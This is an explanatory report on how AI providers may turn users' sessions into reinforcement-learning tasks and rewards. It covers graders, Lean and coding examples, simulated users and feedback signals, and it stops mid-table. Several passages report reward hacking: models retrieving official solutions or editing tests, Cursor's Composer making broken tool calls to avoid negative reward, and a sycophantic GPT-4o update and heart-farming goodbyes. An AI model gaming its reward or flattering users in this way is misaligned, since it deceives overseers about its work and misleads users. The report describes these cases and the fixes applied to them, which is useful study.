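Measuring pass rates takes a lot of compute, because the model has to attempt every candidate several times. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) surveys methods that discard uniform groups, in which every attempt gets the same result, or keep only problems within a certain range of success rates. It notes that these methods still spend compute on the attempts they throw away. Sha and colleagues reduced this waste by having a smaller model try each problem 16 times before training began. In their main experiment, which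 used 250 problems from a public mathematics dataset, this cut the share of uniform groups in the first ten training steps by 55%, with similar final accuracy. It might work less well on research mathematics, where a small model would probably fail every time and so rank all the problems equally. For those problems, a better clue is how often the user had to correct the assistant during the session.

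According to *SIMA 2* (2025), a paper on an agent that acts in virtual worlds, Google DeepMind removed tasks that a person could not finish within a time limit. Most of those tasks came from participants under contract to Google, so the paper is evidence that a leading lab filters tasks by difficulty, but not that it filters users' sessions this way.

### Checkable answers and new problems

A hard problem is of little use for RL unless attempts at it can be scored reliably. *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes nearly the whole selection process. The researchers collected real users' queries along with their feedback on the answers. Trained annotators kept queries whose users had been satisfied, and dropped those that were trivial, could be answered in one or two superficial searches, or were highly subjective with no evidence to check against. The researchers used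 the remaining queries as seeds for training tasks.

This is good evidence that developers can turn ordinary users' requests into training material. But the method would miss some of the most valuable requests, because keeping only those from satisfied users removes the problems the system failed to solve.

Whether a prompt can be checked also depends on the grader. *FactBench* needed statements that could be compared with evidence, so it excluded word problems, including one about adding 14 men's suits to 4 women's. An RL grader could mark that sum instantly. The mathematician's lemma is suitable if someone can state it in Lean, the proof checker. A business plan has no single correct answer, so it would need a scoring guide, which is harder to make reliable.

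Novelty is the least documented of the filters. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) started from 1.92 million conversations, grouped them by meaning to remove repeats, and dropped prompts that resembled two public tests. Such comparisons can show that a prompt is unusual within a collection, but not that a lemma is new to mathematics. For that, a provider would have to search the literature, or its own pre-training data, and find nothing close. It has the data and tools to do this, but it is an inference that it does so with users' sessions. Many false lemmas would also pass the search, because they are usually absent from the literature too, so it makes sense to check the answer first.

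### Choosing sessions or choosing people

All of the filters after permission select sessions by their content. A provider could also select by account, using what it knows about a person's profession, institution, subscription or membership of a research-access programme. Looking for university email addresses would cost almost nothing and need no language model. It would also be crude, because it would include professors' requests for recipes and miss any new theorem from an amateur without a university address.

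Selecting prompts by their content favours experts, even if nobody selects particular users. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, studied how professionals use language models and found that experts ask harder questions in their own fields. Scale Labs rated 50.7% of legal professionals' prompts about law as highly difficult, and 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine. The difference between experts and others was smaller in software. Users' professions also correlated strongly with the topics of their prompts.

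Combining filters can quickly raise the share of sessions that come from experts. For illustration, suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions come from experts, and a difficulty filter keeps half of those but only 2% of the others. That leaves 50 expert sessions and 198 others, so the experts' share rises from 1% to 20%. If a second, independent filter has the same pass rates, about 25 expert sessions and 4 others remain, and the share reaches 86%. Real filters overlap, so the second would still raise the share, but by less.

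A mathematician who discovers that a provider trained on her work and that of several colleagues can't conclude that the provider singled them out, because content filters would select much the same people. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the provider's selection rules or a record of which fields the filters read.

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that a provider selects training sessions by the user's profession, institution or subscription. The nearest published case is *Grounded in Reality* (2025), which describes RL training data made from anonymised logs of licensed pharmacists advising customers. The developers got expert conversations by choosing a service where pharmacists give the advice, which is quite different from searching a general chatbot's logs for users who are pharmacists. LMArena says in *Studying the Frontier* that one of its rankings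 includes "only the hardest prompts from expert users", but the ranking compares models and isn't a training set.

The lack of evidence doesn't prove much, because providers publish so little about how they choose training data. OpenAI says it uses training data to develop its models' abilities, "not to build profiles of individuals". But a rule that kept every session from a university account would not require a profile of anyone. The rule would have to run before OpenAI separates conversations from their accounts, or OpenAI would have to leave a label such as "researcher" on the session. However, a provider that can already recognise research-level mathematics from the text has less to gain from knowing who wrote it.

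### OpenAI's free access for researchers

Research-access programmes are an obvious place to look for selection by account, because the provider knows that the users are researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI announced free access for 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports more than 13,000 first-wave applications for 10,000 places, which the company planned to fill by lottery. In November, OpenAI raised the target to 200,000 researchers. Applicants must be research faculty or postdoctoral researchers at an eligible institution and must have published in a relevant field in the past three years.

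The programme's data terms are stricter than those for ordinary personal accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* says that, by default, the company will not train models on application data or on anything participants share through their programme accounts. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* repeats this for the November expansion. The default seems to have applied from the launch, since InternetUA's *OpenAI безкоштовно відкриє доступ до ШІ для 100 тисяч науковців* (2026), a Ukrainian news report published two days later, mentions it.

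OpenAI may still use the data to study how researchers use ChatGPT, and may combine it with publicly available data to do so. It promises to publish findings only in aggregate, de-identified form. The public data could include participants' publication records, so OpenAI could learn a good deal about which researchers bring which problems. The terms allow this as research on usage, but choosing training data would be a different purpose.

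As with a university's Edu account, the protection does not cover a participant's personal subscription. Participants could easily confuse the two, because November's grants also provide ChatGPT Plus seats in a separate researcher workspace.

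## How a prompt becomes a reinforcement-learning environment

A session that has passed all these filters is still only a record of a conversation. Before a model can practise on it, the provider has to turn it into a task that the model can attempt many times without the user there to explain anything. The conversion has seven steps:

1. Write out one task from the session so that it makes sense on its own.
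2. Rebuild the starting state, meaning the files, software and tools as they were before the work began.
3. Write a grader.
4. Test the grader for mistakes and loopholes.
5. Have the model attempt the task many times.
6. Update the model's weights according to the scores.
7. Save the best traces (full records of attempts) for later training.

Developers have published methods for all seven, mostly using public code. In the published case closest to private sessions, Xiaomi collected real programming requests from its own employees and had agents write tests for them (*MiMo-V2.6*, 2026). There is no public account of a provider rebuilding a customer's private code or unpublished proof in this way.

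### Writing a task that stands alone

People rarely explain a whole task in one message. The mathematician might paste in her draft and define one of her terms only an hour later, when the assistant misunderstands it. The description of the task therefore has to draw on the whole session.

The end of a session often shows what the user wanted more clearly than the beginning does. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that programmers' descriptions of bugs are often vague or don't match the final code change. The team therefore had a model rewrite each description from that change and its tests. The new version states the problem, the required behaviour, and any names or formats the solution must use.

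*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that reverses the order even further, with the grader written before the instruction. Software makes a change in a working system, such as creating a record, and logs the effects. A model writes a program that checks for those effects, then writes an instruction that would lead to them. A provider could use the final state of a user's session in the same way.

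A task description written from the finished solution can give that solution away. Xiaomi told its model to leave out implementation details when it wrote descriptions from finished code. But a description that leaves out too much makes the task impossible. The Qwen Team, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), found instructions only a few words long, and others that referred to private Slack discussions the model couldn't open. Faulty tasks were much more common among those a model never solved than among those it usually solved, so a provider that searches for hard problems will collect broken ones too.

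### Rebuilding the files and tools

A coding task needs the project as it was before the work began, along with all the software it depends on. Developers usually put these in a container, an isolated workspace that they can copy and reset. Setting one up automatically often fails. The KwaiKAT Team's agents succeeded with 16.5% of environments at first. Templates and a library of earlier successful setups raised this to 57.2%, and the team ended up with more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages. A setup counted as successful if it found more than 90% of the expected tests and gave the same results each time.

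Other groups report similar progress. In *EnvAgent* (2026), a group of agents got an average of 43.5 out of 54 projects running, compared with 23.5 for Codex and Claude Code. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 environments in nine languages. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), RL in environments of this kind raised one Qwen model's score on a public coding test from about 32% to a peak of 42%.

A provider may be able to skip much of this work for its own users' sessions. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a method in which a model turns the commands an agent ran while setting up a project into a reusable recipe. Coding sessions often contain the same kind of commands. If the agent ran on the provider's servers, the provider has also hosted the working project, though Codex has a separate setting for training on full environments. According to a talk summary by the conference organiser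 AI Engineer, Cursor's system for running agents on users' code also supplies its RL environments. Sharing that system is not evidence that users' code enters training.

Recordings can replace source code when the task involves someone else's app. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 50 apps from 1,570 recordings of people completing tasks in the real ones. However, each recording shows only one route through an app. In the real Meituan app, for example, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation message. A copy built by another method switched the setting off immediately but still passed a check of the final setting.

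Wang and colleagues therefore replayed the recordings inside their copies and compared every stage. Of 200 recorded workflows, 91.1% matched on all six checks, against 59.8% for the best competing method. Accuracy also mattered for training. With independent replay, 94.0% of the improvement from training in the copies carried over to real devices, compared with 54.7% when the builders checked their own work.

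Mathematics needs much less equipment. The starting state is Lean, its public library of known results, and whatever definitions the user introduced.

### Choosing a grader

The session also determines which graders the provider can use.

| Grader | What it checks | What the session has to supply | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Whether the code behaves as required | The project, its setup, and tests or a final version to base them on | Tests miss a bug or reject a valid solution |
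| Known final answer | Whether the answer matches a stored one | A question with one answer, and good reason to trust that answer | Wrong reasoning reaches the right answer |
| Proof checker | Whether every step of a formal proof follows | An exact statement with all definitions; the user's proof is optional | The formal statement means something else |
| Scoring guide applied by a model | Whether the work meets a list of criteria | The request, and any standards the user revealed later | The judging model is inconsistent or easy to fool |
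| The user's final version | How closely the work resembles it | The final version | A good solution that differs scores badly |

Unit tests are small programs that run part of a project and compare the result with the expected one. The usual way to validate them is to run them on the code before and after applying the known solution. At least one test must fail on the old code, and all must pass on the new code. Xiaomi repeated this eight times per task to remove tests whose results changed by chance. It also had an agent attempt each task four times, and a second agent judge the attempts independently. Xiaomi reviewed the tests if the second agent considered a passing solution wrong or a failing one right.

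When a task has a stored answer, the easiest way to grade an attempt is to compare it with that answer, which could be a number or the place where a program crashes. In Xiaomi's security tasks, the model has to trigger a known bug, and the grader accepts an attempt only if the type and location of the crash match the original report. A developer who pastes a crash report into a session supplies both details.

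Scoring guides make it possible to train on requests that have no single right answer, such as help with a business plan. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes instructions for a model to write a scoring guide from any chatbot prompt. The guide has 5 to 10 weighted criteria, and a non-expert should be able to apply it. For the business plan, one criterion might be that the sales forecast agrees with the attached spreadsheet. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes generating checklists for 130,000 real user requests from WildChat. The checklists were more objective when the model that wrote them could also see candidate replies. A provider already has such replies, because the assistant gave them during the session.

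When the task is to reproduce something, attempts can be graded by comparing them with the user's final version alone. Xiaomi, for instance, scored copies of a visual design by how closely their pixels matched the original. Grading most work by similarity would be unfair, because two good business plans may have little in common. For such work, the final version is more useful for checking other graders. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a model that writes a scoring guide must confirm that a trusted answer meets all the essential criteria. If the guide would fail the plan that the user was happy with, the guide is probably wrong.

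### Example: a conjecture becomes a Lean task

Suppose the mathematician conjectures that if you choose *n* + 1 different whole numbers from 1 to 2*n*, one of them always divides another. (This old result, which any current model can prove, stands in here for a new one.) She first tries to show that one number must be exactly double another, until the assistant finds the counterexample 1, 3, 4 and 5, chosen from 1 to 6. An attempt to pair up neighbouring numbers also fails.

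Then she finds the key lemma. Every whole number is an odd number multiplied by a power of two, so 12 is 3 × 4 and 6 is 3 × 2. If two numbers have the same odd part, the smaller divides the larger. There are only *n* odd numbers between 1 and 2*n*, so among *n* + 1 numbers at least two must share an odd part, which proves the conjecture.

The provider's software removes her name, her co-author's name and her university. The conjecture, the counterexample, both failed attempts and the lemma all survive. A model then writes the conjecture in Lean:

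```
theorem task (n : ℕ) (A : Finset ℕ)
    (range : A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 (2 * n))
    (size : n < A.card) :
    ∃ a ∈ A, ∃ b ∈ A, a ≠ b ∧ a ∣ b := by
  sorry
```

In words, any set *A* of more than *n* whole numbers from 1 to 2*n* contains two different numbers *a* and *b* such that *a* divides *b*. The word "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which the model has to supply. Her lemma doesn't appear, because it would give away the main idea. The provider could make the lemma a separate, easier task.

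Small mistakes in the statement can ruin the task. Without the condition *a* ≠ *b*, the theorem is trivial, since every number divides itself, and all attempts will pass. If the range starts at 0 instead of 1, the theorem is false when *n* = 0, because the set containing only 0 has no second member. Every attempt will then fail, making the problem look extremely hard. Lean accepts both faulty statements because it cannot check whether they match what the mathematician meant.

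Such errors are fairly common. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports that 19% of the formal statements that a leading system produced from graduate-level analysis changed the original meaning. The agents in *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) did better. They converted 20 published optimisation papers into Lean, complete with proofs, and experts judged 473 of the 494 items faithful to the originals. The other 21 had also passed Lean's checks, including one in which the agents had assumed key facts that they should have proved.

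Sometimes the source itself is wrong. Of 227 textbook statements in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 18 were false as written or had lost their context during extraction. An unpublished draft probably contains more mistakes than a textbook, though they may also be found and corrected during a long session.

Translation takes a fair amount of computing. For each of two papers that Bai and colleagues used to compare models, writing and checking the statements took roughly 1.2 to 1.6 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write). Before that, the team had built a library of background results from a textbook. A proof in a field that Lean's public library barely covers would need similar preparation.

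The model makes 64 attempts, and Lean accepts three. The grader also has to reject any attempt that leaves "sorry" in place or introduces a new axiom, because either would let the model assume what it was supposed to prove. The environment in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) freezes the specification so that the model can't change it. It also takes the score from the checker's record, so claiming that a proof works doesn't raise the score.

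The group's mean reward is 3/64, or about 0.047, and the standard deviation is about 0.211. The GRPO formula therefore gives each success an advantage of about +4.5 and each failure about −0.22. If half of the attempts had passed, each success would have had an advantage of only +1. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Cursor leaves out the division by the standard deviation because it can exaggerate tiny differences between attempts that are all equally correct. Without that division, each success has an advantage of about +0.95, compared with +0.5 in an evenly split group, so rare successes stand out less.

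The update makes the reasoning in the three successful attempts more probable. One of these proofs might compare odd parts, as hers did, while another might use induction on *n*. The update usually applies only to text the model wrote itself, so the model does not learn to imitate the wording of the task.

### Example: a private repository becomes a coding task

A small company keeps its invoicing software in a private repository, which stores the project's code and its earlier versions. A programmer asks a coding agent why the tax on some invoices is a cent too low. The software rounds the tax on each item separately. At a 20% rate, the tax on a $0.12 item is 2.4 cents, which the software rounds to 2, so the tax on two items comes to 4 cents. The tax on both together is 4.8 cents, which rounds to 5. After some argument, the programmer accepts a fix that rounds once per invoice. Her final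 commit, or saved version, changes three files and adds a test that passes only if the tax is 5 cents.

To build the task, the provider restores the project to its state before the request, splits the final commit into the fix and the new test, and hides both from the model. The new test fails on the old code, which gives 4 cents, and passes after the fix. The project's older tests should pass both before and after the fix, so that a model can't succeed if it fixes the tax but breaks something else.

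The difficult part is writing the task description. If the description is only that tax totals are sometimes wrong, the model can't tell which rounding rule the company needs, which the programmer may have explained in a meeting. If it is an instruction to move the rounding from one named function to another, it reveals the fix. A fair description includes the rule and leaves the model to find the code responsible, although in such a small task the rule is already most of the answer.

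The hidden test may be unfair as well. If it calls a function that the programmer happened to create, it will reject solutions that give that function a different name. The Qwen Team found tests that checked something unrelated to the description, and others whose expected output included a spelling mistake from the original solution.

Removing the company's identity is harder here than with the proof. Its name may appear in file names and in code that breaks if the name is changed, and the test data may include information about real customers. Even if the provider replaces all of these, the software's design remains.

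One repository can supply many tasks. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* describes building environments for up to ten proposed changes per repository. Tasks based on other changes from around the same time can share these environments. If the project has plenty of tests, the provider can also create problems that nobody asked about. In Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an agent deletes a feature while keeping the rest of a project working, and the model has to write it again. Kourabi and Patel describe another method, SWE-smith, in which one model inserts bugs and the model being trained repairs them. They point out that a laboratory with access to private repositories could combine real changes and artificial bugs in the same environments.

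### Attempts that pass without solving the task

Most graders look only at the final result. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) explains that this is risky when an agent can run commands, because it may be able to edit the tests or report a check that it never ran. In the invoicing example, a model that can see the test might write code that returns 5 cents for just that invoice, without fixing the rounding.

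When the Qwen Team reviewed attempts from one of its models, 21% had searched the project's history and 4% had retrieved some form of the official solution. Attempts that retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% of all attempts. The team then filtered out poor tasks and monitored how the model reached its results. On three versions of a public coding test, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

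Closing the loopholes takes repeated work, because any leftover file can reveal the answer. Cursor found that its model had recovered part of a deleted function from an old cache, a file that programs keep to save time. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes reducing each project's history to a single commit so that the model can't look up the later fix. Xiaomi built an agent solely to find ways to cheat, then repaired the environments and ran the agent again until it could no longer find any.

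Cheating is easier to prevent when the code is private. Xiaomi lists five ways its model cheated on public projects, such as installing a newer release that already contained the fix. All five depended on someone having published the solution. The invoicing company's fix is not online, so a provider would only have to remove copies from the environment itself.

Another reason a provider might prefer a real project to an imitation is that an unrealistic environment can change how a model behaves. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, says that a model sometimes detects that its environment is fake and tries tricks to get a better reward. He therefore wants training environments to resemble a user's computer as closely as possible.

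### What happens to the successful traces

After the RL update, the provider can add the traces of the three accepted proofs and the successful invoice fixes to the fine-tuning examples for its next model. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies behind the leaders are especially interested in this, because running RL on a very large scale is difficult. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI combines data from its different projects and reuses it in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training.

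A trace that passes the grader is not always worth copying. The KwaiKAT Team removed or gave less weight to traces that relied on shortcuts, and scored the rest on criteria such as how well the model had investigated the problem and checked its work. The team also gave the model hints about where to look on tasks it had never solved, which raised its success rate on them from zero to roughly 20%. It then kept each correct solution and had a model write a new trace leading to it that didn't mention the hint.

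A provider could do the same with the mathematician's session. If all 64 attempts failed, the provider could add the hint "compare the odd parts", collect a correct proof and produce a new trace without the hint. A later model would then learn her idea from what looked like another model's independent reasoning. There is no public evidence that a provider has done this with a user's proof, but someone who examined only the final trace could not rule it out.

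Models can also learn from other models. The KwaiKAT Team trained separate specialists, in areas such as software engineering and web programming, and then trained one model to learn from all of them. In a setup like this, a company could train a mathematics specialist on a private lemma, then release a model that learned from the specialist but was never given the task itself.

### Simulated users

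A provider can also use logs to train a model that plays the user. Agents that help people need training in conversation, because users leave things out, change their minds and object to answers. Hiring people to talk to a model millions of times would be slow and expensive. Cursor considers the user much harder to simulate than the computer.

The simplest solution is to ask an existing model to play the user. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu et al., 2025) does this in eight environments with 3,426 training tasks. In one environment, the agent being trained helps the simulated user book a trip and has to discover their preferences. In another, it has to work out a hidden rule for numbers. Fixed rules determine whether the agent succeeded, and the simulated user only supplies the conversation.

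Agents learned faster and performed better when GPT-4o played the user, but those trained with a cheaper open model, Qwen3-32B, still performed well when GPT-4o later played that role. Without fine-tuning on examples before RL, agents stopped improving early.

The weakness of this approach is that AI assistants are unusually helpful when they play users. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench, which measures how well agents use software tools to serve customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82% to 84% when leading models played the customers. An agent that practises only with such models gets used to people who explain everything clearly.

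MIMESIS, which Meta published in October 2026, is a model built specifically to play the user. Phan and colleagues started with open Qwen models of two sizes and trained them in three stages:

- The models learned to predict what a person would write next in a conversation, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections. This reverses the usual training, in which the model learns to write the assistant's replies.
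- They then trained on 2,155 conversations from a collection called ThoughtTrace, whose participants had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. The models learned to write a private thought before each message.
- In the final stage, RL rewarded them for realistic behaviour in 24 types of task. One of these used customer-service scenarios and 13 awkward habits that the researchers had identified in ThoughtTrace.

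The most common habit was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included adding requirements late in the conversation and refusing to answer a clarifying question. The reward depended mostly on whether the simulated customer showed the chosen habit at a suitable moment, and was halved if the model described the habit instead of acting it out.

The larger version scored 94.0 on a test of how closely simulated conversations match real ones, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, the best of the other models. On a broader test of simulation ability, it led by only 65.7 to 64.9.

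The researchers then froze MIMESIS and used it to train agents, following the approach of Qian and colleagues. They tested the agents with nine other simulated users in eight environments, three of which they had held out from training. Agents that had practised with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.10, and those that had practised with MIMESIS averaged 29.54. The average rose to 31.09 with a further method, in which another model read the simulated user's private thoughts and wrote notes on how each reply could have been better, and training then favoured the parts of the reply that fitted the notes.

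The improvement is modest, but the agents trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine users. Those users were all models, so the experiment doesn't show that real people would notice a difference. Qian and colleagues did test their agents with real people, who sometimes got better results than the simulated users because they guided the agent cooperatively. That seems to contradict Meta's finding that people are harder to serve, but the tasks were different, and volunteers testing a research system may be more patient than customers.

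Phan and colleagues list research collections as their training sources, not Meta's own chat logs. A provider's logs would be far larger and would show how its own customers behave. Such logs lack users' explanations of their thinking, but a provider could have a model guess these. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes generating a hidden judgement for every user message in WildChat.

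If the mathematician's session were used to build such a simulator, it would mainly contribute her way of working, such as how she objects to a bad argument and when she loses patience. Agents would then practise with an imitation of many users, including her, without her name or proof needing to appear in their tasks. Removing personal details from the session first would do little to prevent this, because the session is useful for her reactions.

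### What the provider gains

An expert at a company that sells environments has to invent a realistic problem, solve it and check the solution. A good user session already contains the problem, a solution and confirmation that it is right, as well as wrong turns that suggest where a model will struggle. Competitors can't get the same task unless the user also gave the problem to another assistant. The provider still has to pay for converting the session, checking the grader and running the attempts.

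Private code is probably the clearest case. Demand for coding environments is so high that Kourabi and Patel believe companies are buying failed startups just to get another private repository. They name no examples, but the claim makes sense given the advantages of unpublished code.

However, public or synthetic tasks are often good enough. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes a system that turns entire public projects into tasks. The model receives a specification and has to rebuild the project without seeing the original, and an agent repairs faulty tasks. Cursor, which has access to many programmers' sessions, used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for the previous version. It based them on real codebases but did not say whose they were.

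A provider gains little from a session if the problem is too easy or impossible to grade, or if success depends on something the provider can't copy, such as a company's live database. It also gains little from most routine mathematics, because published papers contain more lemmas than any company has so far turned into tasks.

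## How users' reactions become the reward

A session can be useful for training even if nobody could build an environment from it. If a user asks for a wedding speech and then complains that it is too long, the provider can use that judgement as the reward, without rebuilding any files or writing a grader.

Feedback is explicit when the user gives it deliberately, for instance by clicking thumbs-down, and implicit when the provider infers it from something the user did for another reason, such as deleting the assistant's code.

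### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart | Whether the user felt strongly enough to click | Few people rate replies, and pleasant replies do well |
| Accepted or rejected suggestion | Whether the code looked useful at that moment | The user may delete it later |
| Code kept or deleted | Whether the code survived | Bad code can survive, and plans can change |
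| The user's edits | How the reply differed from what the user settled for | The final version may be a quick workaround |
| Rephrased request | Whether the reply missed something | The user may simply want something new |
| Written complaint | What the user disliked | The user may be wrong |
| Abandoned session | Only that the user stopped | The user may have been satisfied or have given up |

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, counted some of these signals by having GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% repeated a request with feedback, 4.8% repeated one without feedback, and only 1.3% expressed approval. Approval is rare partly because satisfied users tend to leave,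 which also makes an abandoned session hard to interpret.

The feedback category is broad. In one example, a user who has received 20 themes for a summer camp asks for "20 more make them creative", which could be a complaint about the first 20 or just a request for more.

Researchers are also trying signals that users don't know they are giving. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a reward model that takes mouse and eye movements as input, so real people have to look at the new replies in every round of training.

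### Hearts in Meta's chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the hearts that people can add to replies in its Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. When the share of replies that a new user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

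Meta trained a small model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million examples, 100,000 of which had received one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions correlated closely (0.95) with actual changes in how often users gave hearts. Meta then used the predictor as a reward to train a larger model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting versions on live users.

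With a small weight on hearts, users gave 9.7% more of them, and the model's helpfulness score fell by 4%. With three times that weight, hearts rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase amounts to about three more per 10,000 replies.

The share of the model's replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.8%, because people often add a heart at the end of a conversation and replies with that word were twice as likely as average to have one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. The predictor was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. If the mathematician gave a heart to the assistant's version of her proof, a model like this would learn more about the proof's tone than about whether it was correct.

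### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was so sycophantic that it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

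OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change, so its account doesn't show that the ratings alone would have caused the problem.

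The tests before release missed the problem partly because they also relied on users' reactions. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings and other measures. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. If a company uses ratings both to train a model and to decide whether to release it, it is likely to miss the faults that the training encouraged.

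OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, let some users try certain updates early, and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when user tests looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop training on ratings, and its terms in late 2026 still allow it to train on a rated conversation even if the user has opted out. By September 2026, it was hiring the Project Lily contractors, who can mark down flattery that users would have rewarded.

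### Cursor's live training

Cursor has described in unusual detail how it trains its autocomplete model, Tab, on users' reactions. Tab suggests the next change as a programmer types and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor turns a user's decision to accept or reject a suggestion into a reward.

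In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's average reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 40% the average reward is +0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15. Cursor's real formula also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

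This kind of RL needs reactions to the current model, because each update changes what the model would suggest. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions to it and updates it again. In 2025, each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore probably stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the model seems mainly to have learned when not to suggest anything.

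By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle goes as follows:

1. Software in the user's editor records how the user responds to Composer's work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts them into rewards.
3. The training software updates the model's weights.
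4. Cursor tests the new version, including on CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions in a day. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and found modest improvements. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

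Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken tool calls, so the model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, and never received a negative reward for those failures. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed from its monitoring that the model was editing less, and changed the reward.

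Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users want their work done. The argument is plausible for an agent that stops editing code, but much less so for flattery, since the users who tried OpenAI's update before release seemed to like it.

Cursor's posts are direct evidence that a provider turns users' behaviour into rewards for a model already in use, but they do not specify which customers' sessions are included. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would learn from how those organisations write code. In May 2026, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model with the AI company SpaceXAI, using "our combined data", which may or may not include live sessions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version for code completion,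 so other developers can copy the basic method.

### Learning from the user's next message

A click shows only whether a reply was good or bad, but a written correction can also show what was wrong with it. Jin and colleagues tested two ways to use this information.

They took the users' messages from WildChat, kept people with between 3 and 100 conversations, and used a language model to find those who gave meaningful feedback. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, they had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, write new replies to fit the conversations. The complaints in the training data were therefore about ChatGPT's original answers, not the new replies.

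In a method called user-guided rewrites, Llama revises a reply in response to the user's complaint. The original and the revision form a pair, with the revision marked as better. Filters remove poor pairs, including any in which a reward model scores the revision below the original.

The other method, user-based rewards, also works when the user never replied. A language model uses the user's past messages to write a persona, a list of up to five points about how that person likes the assistant to answer. Llama then writes 64 replies to a request. A reward model scores each reply using the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a pair.

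Both methods train on the pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO). For any reply *y*, let

*g*(*y*) = log(the model's probability of *y* / a frozen copy's probability of *y*)

The frozen copy is the model before training, so *g* measures how much more likely the reply has become. DPO adjusts the weights to increase

log σ(β[*g*(better reply) − *g*(worse reply)])

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training separates the two replies. The model therefore learns from comparisons between replies, without needing a score for each one during the update.

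The main test used held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether each new reply was better than ChatGPT's original. The table shows how often o3 chose the new reply, along with results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of following instructions.

| Training | Fits the user's preferences | Follows instructions | Overall | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
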